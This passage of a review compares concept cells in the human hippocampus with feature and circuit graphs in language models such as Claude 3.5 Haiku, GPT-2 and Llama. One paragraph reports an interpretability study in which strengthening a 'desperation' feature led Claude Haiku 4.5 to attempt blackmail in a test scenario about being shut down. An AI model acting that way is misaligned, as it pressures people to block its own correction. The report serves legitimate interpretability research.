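Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded 993 units in eight patients. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these 132 units responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on average. To find out whether the cells responded to a person or just to a particular photograph, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person or object.

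One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, even those of her with the actor Brad Pitt. The researchers scored each unit by the probability that a random picture of its preferred person draws more spikes than a random picture of anything else. A unit with no preference scores 0.5, and the Aniston unit scored 1. The researchers called a unit invariant if its score was higher than those for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures, and 51 of the 132 units passed. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people, or to a person and an object, so a unit could count as invariant without being specific to one thing.

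Some units also respond to written names, which look nothing like faces. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and to the letters of her name, but not to Catwoman when someone else wore the costume. Eight units responded to both an individual and the matching name. Another unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House, so its firing followed what the patient took the building to be. Rey and colleagues describe a later experiment in which such cells also responded when a synthetic voice spoke the name.

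*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, by Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), defines a concept cell more strictly, as one that responds to exactly one of the pictures and also to the written name of what that picture shows. Of 1,415 units in 17 patients, 86 qualified, and many kept the same preference for at least 24 hours.

Some researchers suspect that cells that seem to prefer certain people actually respond to visual features those people's faces share. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) objects that the study behind this suggestion showed each picture only once and counted weak responses. Quian Quiroga is defending his own discovery, but shared facial features would not explain the responses to names.

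### Cells that respond to two concepts

If concepts are nodes in a graph, a neuron that responds to two concepts might mark an edge between them. Arruda and Quian Quiroga mention a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast.

In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) tested whether such pairs are more than coincidences. In 99 recording sessions with 49 patients, they found 261 units that responded to more than one picture. After 24 of the sessions, the patients rated how closely 10 to 15 of the pictures were related to one another, on a scale from 0 to 10. One neuron responded to two celebrities and three of the patient's relatives. On a standardised scale with an average of zero, pairs among these five people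 scored 0.89, while pairs of one of them and someone the neuron did not respond to scored 0.12. The difference was statistically significant across the 19 single neurons with ratings, but not across 13 units that mixed several neurons.

Patients could not rate the thousands of possible pairs in a session, so De Falco and colleagues also used web searches to score each pair, comparing the number of pages that mention both names with the numbers that mention each one. These scores agreed with the personal ratings better than chance for 11 of 12 patients. Across all 261 units, pairs of concepts that shared a unit again had higher scores than other pairs. Neither similar-looking pictures nor fame explained the result. Broad categories did not explain it either, since two actors who shared a neuron were more closely associated than other pairs of actors.

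The pattern is clear on average but weak in individual cells. Of the units that the researchers could test this way, only 19% had joint responses that significantly matched the web scores, compared with the 5% expected by chance. One neuron fired for two of the scientists who worked with the patient but not for a third. Neurons recorded on the same wire showed no tendency to respond to related concepts, so two neurons' closeness in the tissue does not indicate that their concepts are related.

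### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose the medial temporal lobe has *N* relevant cells and each concept activates a fraction γ of them, or γ*N* cells. If the brain assigned cells to concepts at random, any two concepts would share γ²*N* cells, which is a fraction γ of the cells that each concept activates.

In *When shared concept cells support associations* (2021), Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues take γ to be about 0.23%, based on earlier recordings, and use De Falco and colleagues' data for the measured overlaps. The table applies these figures to an imaginary region of one million cells, in which each concept activates 2,300.

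| Pair of concepts | Share of one concept's cells that respond to the other | Shared cells per million |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.23% | about 5 |
| Unrelated, measured | under 1% | under 23 |
| Related, measured | 4–5% | 92–115 |

Related concepts therefore share about 20 times as many cells as random assignment predicts. That figure is somewhat uncertain because it combines estimates from different studies. The prediction also assumes that all cells are equally responsive. If some respond to many more concepts than others, even unrelated concepts will share more than 0.23% of their cells. Comparing related pairs with unrelated ones is safer because De Falco and colleagues measured both in the same way. In that comparison, the overlap is at least four times as large for related pairs.

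Even so, about 95% of the cells for one concept do not respond to a closely related one. The overlap may be larger just after someone learns an association. De Falco and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which patients learned to pair people with places, and about 40% of the neurons began responding to the newly paired person or place. They infer that only a small fraction of the cells that first encode an association keep encoding it long term.

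### Comparing a tie with a strawberry

Shared cells reflect associations that people already have, but people can also compare any two things on request. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) asked twelve patients a question such as "Bigger?", showed them two pictures in turn, and had them choose the picture that best answered the question. The researchers found 61 concept cells, each of which responded to only one of the four pictures in use and fired more for questions that named that picture.

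One of these cells responded to a picture of a tie. When a picture of a strawberry followed the tie, the cell fired during that picture too, about 400 milliseconds later than it would have fired for a tie. Of the 61 cells, 33 responded in this way to pictures that did not otherwise activate them.

Two control tasks tested whether the late response was a leftover from the first picture. In one, patients saw the same kind of sequence but only counted red crosses between the pictures. In the other, they compared both pictures with a third object named in the question. The late response to the second picture disappeared in both tasks. But when the question named the tie, about a third of the concept cells for the named objects fired late during both following pictures. The late response was also not significant when patients judged which picture was brighter, which they could do without thinking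 about what the pictures showed.

A likely explanation is that patients recall the tie to compare it with the strawberry. If so, the cell's firing indicates that the tie is one of the items being compared. It does not show which aspect the patient is comparing, because Bausch and colleagues pooled the questions about size, price and other aspects of meaning. Patients could also make this comparison even if ties and strawberries had no lasting link, and so no edge in a graph of long-term relatedness.

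Bausch and colleagues also examined 22 pairs of nearby concept cells whose preferred pictures appeared one after the other. When the patient had to compare the two, the cells tended to fire in a particular order during the second picture, most often the second picture's cell and then the first's. As with the microchip's Granger graph, this is evidence that one cell's firing predicts the other's, but it doesn't show that one influences the other, since a third group of neurons could drive both.

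### Why shared cells do not show causal influence

The overlap between the cells that respond to Aniston and those that respond to Kudrow tracks people's judgements of how closely concepts are associated, so it supports a relatedness edge. A causal edge would require that changing the activity of the Aniston cells changes the activity of the Kudrow cells.

Gastaldi and colleagues show that shared cells could produce such an effect. They simulated a network in which the cells for each concept excite one another, so activating some of them activates the rest. With one choice of settings, two concepts that shared more than 22% of their cells merged, and recalling one always brought up the other. In another version, with inhibition that made concepts compete, two concepts could be active together only if they shared at least about 5% of their cells. The measured overlap of 4–5% is close to this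 lower limit. But both limits depend on the assumed properties of the neurons, and the connections that a causal edge would need are also assumed.

The same overlap could arise without any such influence. Regions outside the medial temporal lobe might recognise each actress and separately activate the shared cell, which would then reflect the association without helping anyone recall it. Or a cell might stand only for Kudrow and fire at Aniston's picture because the patient thinks of Kudrow. De Falco and colleagues argue against this last explanation because the neurons they recorded responded after 253 milliseconds on average, compared with 409 in an earlier study where patients recalled one picture on seeing another.

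Damage to the medial temporal lobe gives some very coarse causal evidence. Surgeons removed much of this region from both sides of the brain of a patient, H.M., who then could not form new memories. Arruda and Quian Quiroga note that H.M. still did about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. Concept cells therefore cannot be the only place where the brain stores what it knows about a concept. Niediek and colleagues think of them as pointers to knowledge in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

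A direct test would be to silence the cells that two concepts share and check whether one concept still reminds the patient of the other. Researchers can turn a single feature up or down in a language model, but in a patient, a current strong enough to affect one concept cell would probably also affect its neighbours, which respond to unrelated things. Rey and colleagues mention an experiment in which patients used their thoughts to control which of two images appeared on a screen, through the firing of the corresponding neurons. This shows that thinking of a person can activate the cell, but it doesn't test whether activating the cell makes the patient think of that person.

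### The sampling problem

Recording sessions in Quian Quiroga and colleagues' study yielded an average of 47 units each, from a region with many millions of neurons. If a concept activates 0.23% of cells, a random sample of 47 has about a 10% chance of including at least one that responds to it. If 4% of the concept's cells also respond to a particular related concept, the chance of recording a cell that the two share is about 0.0023 × 0.04 × 47, or 0.4%. Researchers would need around 230 sessions with the same person to expect one such cell. By pooling many pairs of concepts and many patients, they can detect a general tendency for related concepts to share cells, but they cannot draw any one person's concept graph.

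The small number of pictures also makes the cells look more specialised than they are. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 concepts and each cell responds to 0.23% of them, which is 23. A set of 100 pictures would contain, on average, 0.23 of these. A cell that responded only to Jennifer Aniston might have 22 other preferred concepts that nobody showed. Calling it a "Jennifer Aniston cell" has the same weakness as calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor", since both labels depend on what the experimenters happened to compare. Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued in 2005 that they would probably not have found effective pictures so quickly if each cell responded to only one thing. A small set of pictures can also miss concept cells, and Niediek and colleagues note that any of their unresponsive units might have been a concept cell for something they did not show.

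Doctors, not experimenters, decide where the electrodes go, and all the patients have severe epilepsy. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) notes that scans cannot reliably show which part of the hippocampus a microwire has reached. Other researchers look for graphs that people have learned using ordinary brain imaging, which avoids surgery but averages over neurons with unrelated preferences.

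### Concepts, episodes or context

Suppose you meet a friend in a café. On one view, some cells in your hippocampus fire for the friend and others for the café, and together they encode the memory. Indexing theory holds instead that a group of cells stands for that particular meeting and would not fire if you met the friend elsewhere. If the theory is right, the nodes in the hippocampus include events as well as concepts.

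Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, present evidence for the second view. Sixteen patients imagined vivid scenes that each linked an animal to two pictures, and later recalled the pictures when they saw the animal. Of 585 hippocampal neurons, 136 fired unusually strongly both when the patient formed a particular memory and when they recalled it, significantly more neurons than in shuffled data. The researchers had excluded neurons that responded to the animal. In a second experiment, they used a separate picture test to help rule out concept cells, and still found 38 of 216 neurons that fired this way. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* also reports a sparse signal for individual remembered words, which appeared only in the hippocampus.

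Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that each scene in Kolibius and colleagues' experiments happened only once, so the match between learning and recall rests on a single pair of measurements. The patient may also have thought of the same concept both times. After adjusting for the smaller number of forgotten scenes, Kolibius and colleagues found no significant difference between the number of these neurons for remembered and forgotten scenes, which fits poorly with the episode view.

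To separate the two views, an experiment needs different memories of the same person. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) had nine patients learn two stories about each of two people, or in some sessions two places. In one story, the narrator met the actor Jackie Chan at the Iguazu Falls. Of 33 units that preferred one of the people or places, 32 responded equally to both stories. A decoder using the activity of all the recorded units identified the person or place 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

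This is strong evidence that many cells respond to the same person in different stories. But the patients went through each story 10 to 15 times. This repetition makes the measurements more reliable, but it also makes the stories less like real episodes, which happen once. Kolibius and colleagues chose one-off scenes for that reason. Neither experiment combines one-off episodes with several memories of the same person.

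The 2026 study by Bausch and colleagues suggests that the brain keeps context largely separate from content. It used the same kind of picture comparison as their earlier work and treated the question asked about the pictures as the context. Among 3,109 neurons, 597 distinguished the pictures and 200 the questions, with 73 doing both. The figure of 597 is inflated because the researchers had chosen pictures already known to excite some of the neurons. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question. Chance would produce about three, so such cells exist, but they seem to be a small minority.

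The same study found that when a picture cell fired in the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus, a question cell in the hippocampus tended to fire about 40 milliseconds later. This tendency was absent before the experiment and lasted after it ended, as would be expected if the task had strengthened a connection. However, it was significant in only three of six sessions, from two patients, and it is again only a correlation. The University of Bonn (2026), where the researchers work, says an important next step is to deliberately disrupt the interaction between these neurons.

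Niediek and colleagues looked for traces of a whole story in patients' brain activity during sleep. They built an illustrated story from pictures that excited each patient's neurons, and the patient learned it in the evening. During deep sleep, pairs of hippocampal concept cells for items in the story fired together more than other pairs with similar firing rates. The difference was largest during ripples (brief bursts of fast activity), when the average correlation was 0.18 for the story pairs and 0.04 for the others. This comparison included only 13 pairs of concept cells. In a larger set of 114 pairs of picture-selective cells, those that fired together most during recall also did so in later sleep, but not before the patient learned the story.

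In rats, cells that fire at successive places along a path fire in the same order during later sleep. Many of the human cell pairs also had a preferred order, usually firing less than 25 milliseconds apart. But in the hippocampus during deep sleep, this order matched the story's order in only 11 of 28 pairs, no better than chance. The cells' joint activity reflected which concepts belonged to the story, but Niediek and colleagues found no transition edges showing which concept came next.

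## Feature and circuit graphs inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published the most developed attempt to draw concept graphs from inside a language model. The company studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model it had released the previous October. Its researchers had full access to the model, so they did not face the limits of hospital recordings. Each graph covers a single prompt, with features as nodes and causal influences as edges.

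### Earlier graphs of image networks

Kori, Natekar and colleagues (2020) had already drawn concept graphs for two medical image networks in *Abstracting Deep Neural Networks into Concept Graphs for Concept Level Interpretability*. One network outlines brain tumours in scans, and the other classifies photographs of the retina. The researchers wanted to let people check the steps behind a prediction.

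Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) named their method, *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, after the biologists' word for a wiring diagram. They built a separate graph for each image category, such as tow trucks, rather than one for the whole network. They ran images of the category through a classifier, divided each image into regions with similar activations, and grouped similar regions from different images into nodes. To draw an edge, they calculated whether moving one layer's activations slightly towards a concept would bring a later layer's activations closer to a concept there. In one network, "wheel" and "asphalt" contributed to "wheel on the road" one layer later. In the last layer, background regions such as road and trees strongly influenced the answer "tow truck", as did the trucks themselves.

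### Replacing neurons with features

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Claude is a transformer, a type of network with two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use neurons to process the information at each token. Many of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so they make poor nodes for a concept graph.

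Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to replace the MLP layers (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). It receives the same inputs and is trained to reproduce the same outputs, but uses a much larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. They call this network a cross-layer transcoder because each feature takes its input from one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

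Training adjusts the substitute to make the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which grows as the substitute's output ŷ moves away from y, the list of numbers that the real MLP outputs at each layer. The second term is a sparsity penalty, added up over all features. Here a is a feature's activation, ‖d‖ is the size of what the feature adds to the outputs per unit of activation, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. Because tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, doubling c · ‖d‖ · a from 3 to 6 raises one feature's penalty only from 0.995 to almost exactly 1, whereas switching on a second feature at the same strength doubles the total. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features.

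Training on the first term alone could produce a substitute that spreads every concept over many features, as the original spreads concepts over neurons, while training on the second alone would switch every feature off. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the training trades for fewer active features. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Neither term rewards features that people can understand, or features that produce the outputs by the same steps as Claude. Ameisen and colleagues hoped that sparsity would favour understandable features, and they tested separately whether the steps matched Claude's.

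### From active features to a graph

To study one prompt, the researchers run Claude on it and record which features are active at each token. They also record the gap between the substitute's output and the real one, and add it back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They keep the attention pattern, which sets how much each token draws on the others, fixed at its values from the real run. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as Claude. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

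Holding attention fixed also makes one feature's influence on another easy to calculate. The influence is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. Suppose a Dallas feature has activation 3 and its connection to a Texas feature has strength 0.4, so the edge between them is 1.2. If a feature for American cities adds 0.5 and an error node adds 0.3, the Texas feature's total input is 2, and 60% of it comes from the Dallas feature. The Texas feature becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold.

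Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A program ranks the nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the output and discards the least important. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Researchers label each feature by hand, reading passages of text that activate it and looking at which next tokens it makes more likely. Then they group features that play the same role. In a prompt that asked for an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. The acronym depended only on the word starting with D, so the researchers treated the three features as one node. They tried to automate this grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

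### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer from a similar sentence in its training data, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

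In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that make the model name a capital city. The Texas and capital features together activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses the Texas features.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. When they pushed the Dallas features below zero, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and identified the California features that appeared in place of the Texas ones. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features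 and switched on these California features, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

The last result is hard to explain if the model relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. It shows that the state representation can determine the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on it compared with the memorised link. The label "Texas" is approximate, since one of the features in the group responds to text about law and government in Texas. The researchers could also replace the Texas features with those for places that are not American states, but some of these replacements needed a stronger intervention.

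For another prompt, Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude wrote a new line ending in "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. They found features like these in only about half of the poems they examined.

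The graph for 36 + 59 had one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph predicted which path would change, but not the exact answer.

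These tests were also somewhat easy to pass. The researchers changed whole groups of features, often by large amounts, and usually reported the layer where the change had the most effect. Some of the agreement between the graph and the network's internal activity is automatic, because the procedure holds earlier layers at the values the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answers. They also fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the graph to fit the results.

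### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so they do not show how well the method works on a typical prompt. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that people needed a few hours to understand even a good graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

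Many of these graphs' failures involve attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and gave it three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to features for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model had picked 1945, because that choice determined where the model attended, and the method takes attention as given. They later found three features that respond to correct answers, but only by searching by hand.

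Error nodes can hide the origin of a response. Claude refused a prompt that asked for password-stealing software in scrambled letters. The substitute model had been trained on ordinary text and reconstructed this unusual prompt poorly, so almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. As a result, nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also omit inactive features, even when it matters that they are inactive. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and these features are on by default. The name Michael Jordan suppresses them, and the model names his sport. A standard graph of that prompt therefore leaves them out. Researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

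Finally, the substitute may take different steps from the original. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' tests on a smaller model, a substitute with separate features for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening one another. The cross-layer version merged the repeated features, which hid this exchange. The researchers measured such differences by making the same change in the corrected substitute and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical). The discrepancies grew with each further layer, so the graphs are more reliable about nearby steps than about long chains.

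### Why one graph for the whole model is harder

An edge from Dallas to Texas in one attribution graph may not hold on other prompts that mention Dallas, but a graph of the whole model would need edges that hold across prompts.

The substitute does have fixed connection strengths. The strength of the direct path between two features is calculated by multiplying the direction in which one writes by the direction in which the other reads. But because of superposition, almost every pair of features overlaps a little, and two features that are never active together can have a strong connection that has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its strongest connections were to unrelated concepts.

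Giving more weight to pairs of features that are often active together produced more sensible connections. But this correction removes important connections in which one feature reliably suppresses another, because the two are never active together. Attention can also carry a feature's influence between two tokens on one prompt and not on another. A fixed list of edges cannot record this unless it also specifies when each edge applies.

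The approach worked better on a narrow task. Among features active on two-digit sums, most connections were easy to understand. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for answers ending in 5.

Researchers can also use a feature's connections to correct its label. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that both respond to text about the colour green and promote the word "green". Both were active when a model was asked the colour of grass, but suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second left it unchanged. The second feature's outgoing connections led mostly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use to specify colours. When the question was about the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to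 the code for blue.

The researchers then asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, to pick out the influential feature in each of ten such groups of lookalikes. They scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), with random guessing averaging 0.5. Given examples of text that activated the features, the model scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Given the features' outgoing connections as well, it scored 0.381. Labels based only on what activates a feature are therefore a poor guide to what the feature does, at least in cases chosen to be difficult.

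The same report also covers a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test scenario, an AI assistant discovers that someone plans to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. The model normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one had connections suggesting that the model would act on that desperation. Strengthening that feature led the model to attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect.

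Another way to go beyond single prompts is to draw one graph per task. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) record a model's activations on many examples of a task and predict each component's activity from a weighted sum of the activity of earlier components. A penalty sets weak weights to zero, and the remaining weights become edges. On 16 artificial test cases with known circuits and one task from a real model, the method recovered the structure about as accurately as leading intervention-based methods, with a fraction of the computation.

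This is a useful check against ground truth, though on circuits much simpler than Claude's. Like the Granger graph of the microchip, the method infers edges from prediction. Its advantage is that the order of the layers is known, so no edge can point backwards. But a hidden common cause can still produce an edge, and Yin and colleagues present their graphs as maps of dependence, not as measurements of causal effect.

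### Different dictionaries of the same model

Everything above depends on the features, and training can produce more than one set of them, called a dictionary. Most tests of dictionary stability have used sparse autoencoders. These simpler relatives of the transcoder reconstruct their input activations instead of predicting an MLP layer's output.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same model and the same text, changing only the random starting values. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Dictionaries that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features overlapped less between runs than an older type that penalises the total activation. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the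 activations, not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

One fairly harmless explanation is that the model has more features than a dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different selection of real ones. A larger dictionary should then fill in the gaps, but larger dictionaries also divide concepts differently. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. Features tended to be narrower in larger dictionaries.

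Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries approach a complete list of basic features as they grow. They moved features between dictionaries of different sizes and found that the smaller ones were incomplete. They also trained a second dictionary on the features of a first and found that many features in large dictionaries can be broken down into combinations of features from smaller ones. For instance, a feature for Texas law might be a mixture of "Texas" and "law". One researcher's concept graph would then have a single node where another's had two, and there would be no way to tell from the dictionaries which graph was right.

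*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that two dictionaries can perform equally well without containing the same features. These studies did not test Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder, so the 30% figure may not apply to it. But its training also rewards only accuracy and sparsity, and those two goals do not determine a unique dictionary.

### Different circuits for the same task

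The edges have a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues showed in tiny networks that many circuits can explain the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for this in real language models, mainly GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The nodes of their circuits are attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) and MLP layers, not concepts.

In the main task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Chen and colleagues used a search program to select a small set of edges that could do this with every other edge set to zero. They then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing edges.

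| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges in the model | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy using only this circuit | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without this circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. Each circuit would have counted as an explanation of the task by the usual standards. Chen and colleagues found similarly low overlaps for other tasks and with other search methods. One method selected different edges when only the names in the sentences changed.

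The circuits are less arbitrary than the 4.1% suggests. Two random selections of this size would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is twice what chance would produce, even though the search was designed to avoid overlap. If the second circuit were fully independent, the model should still do the task without the first. But removing the first circuit lowered the model's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing between two names. Either the shared edges matter a great deal, or the remaining edges interfere with the second circuit.

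Across 20 runs of the search, the circuits had only 11 edges in common, but those 11 alone gave more than 90% accuracy. Three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output, gave 86.7% on their own. Chen and colleagues argue that even this path is not essential. Deleting any one of its edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. They also divided the sentences into two patterns by the order of the names, and for each pattern they found accurate circuits that avoided all three edges. But deleting any two of the three edges reduced the full model's accuracy to about 31%.

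The number of possible circuits also depends on how much behaviour a circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words. The stricter requirement narrowed the possibilities, much as adding measurements did for the fly models.

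Chen and colleagues think each circuit is a real mechanism that can do the task, but that researchers should stop calling it *the* mechanism. Circuits with different wiring would still give the same concept graph if they carried out the same steps. For example, two circuits could both find the name that appears only once but pass it along through different attention heads. We can't tell from the low overlap between the circuits' edges whether they carry out the same steps.

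### Does the Texas step survive a change of method?

Two teams have now repeated the Dallas experiment with another model and other units. The Texas node should disappear under these changes if it was a product of one dictionary. The teams also automated the labelling and grouping that took Anthropic's researchers hours.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B without a dictionary. Its nodes are groups of ordinary MLP neurons. A program groups neurons that respond to the same words in the prompt and have similar effects on the answer, and a language model writes the labels. The researchers still chose the number of groups by hand. They then set all the neurons in one group to zero and checked the model's answer to the Dallas question.

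| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Austin, 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin, 52.7%; Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin, 98.4% |

Without the first of these groups, the model gave the state instead of its capital, as expected if it had identified Texas but lost the instruction to name a capital. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group only weakened the answer. Other neurons may also carry the information about Texas, or this model may also use the shortcut.

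*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, with a ready-made dictionary of features. A language model grouped the features based on short descriptions of them. On 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about American states and half about countries, it found a group for the middle step in 97. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. The model that grouped the features had read each question, which might have biased it towards finding a state or country, but that bias cannot explain the effects of suppressing and strengthening the groups.

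The same broad step therefore appears in three models, with two kinds of dictionary and without one. This is better evidence for a Texas node than any single graph, though it supports the group of features and not the individual features. The evidence also comes from a task that researchers already understood well. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues' labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

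Automatic labels are otherwise about as good as human ones. Arora and colleagues scored labels by how well another language model could use them to predict a group's behaviour. Human and automatic labels did about equally well at predicting which words activate a group (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77), and automatic labels did better at predicting the group's effect on the answer (0.81 against 0.65). Patel and colleagues' program costs about five cents for a small graph, so they ran it on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and used another model to select ten graphs for people to read. Two of these seemed interesting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the sentence had not mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

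Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes led Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. When they switched off 13 neurons that responded to the word "pills" and steered the model towards caution, this rose to 88%, although about a fifth of the answers were then incoherent. They had used the graph to find a cause that nobody had identified in advance.

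### Plain neurons and sparse weights

Arora and colleagues could use neurons because they had earlier found that circuits made of MLP neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of dictionary features. If this holds widely, researchers can avoid choosing between dictionaries, since a model's neurons are the same for everyone who studies it. They would still have to decide how to group the neurons and label the polysemantic ones.

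Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* explains that a neuron in such a model has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary one. The circuits for a set of simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. The circuits could do the tasks without the rest of the network, and deleting their few nodes severely damaged the model's performance.

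*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models individually have a recognisable function, far more than in ordinary models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cites the work on sparse circuits as a sign that researchers may eventually understand networks completely, although some have turned to more modest goals.

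Small circuits should leave less room for rival explanations, but more than one explanation may still fit. A sparse model is also a different network from Claude, and its tidy circuits may result from how it was trained. To connect sparse and ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with simple conversions between their activations at each layer. The combined network has to predict text well even when it switches between sparse and ordinary layers partway through. If the conversions are accurate, researchers could change a readable circuit in the sparse model and test whether the ordinary model responds the same way.

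## Semantic networks inferred from the words people list

In the 1960s nobody could record a concept cell or trace features inside a neural network, so psychologists who wanted a graph of human concepts had to infer it from what people said and how long they took to say it. They called these graphs semantic networks and first tested them by timing people's reactions to short sentences. Later researchers used the lists people produce when asked to name animals, a task doctors also use to look for signs of dementia.

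### Canaries, birds and animals

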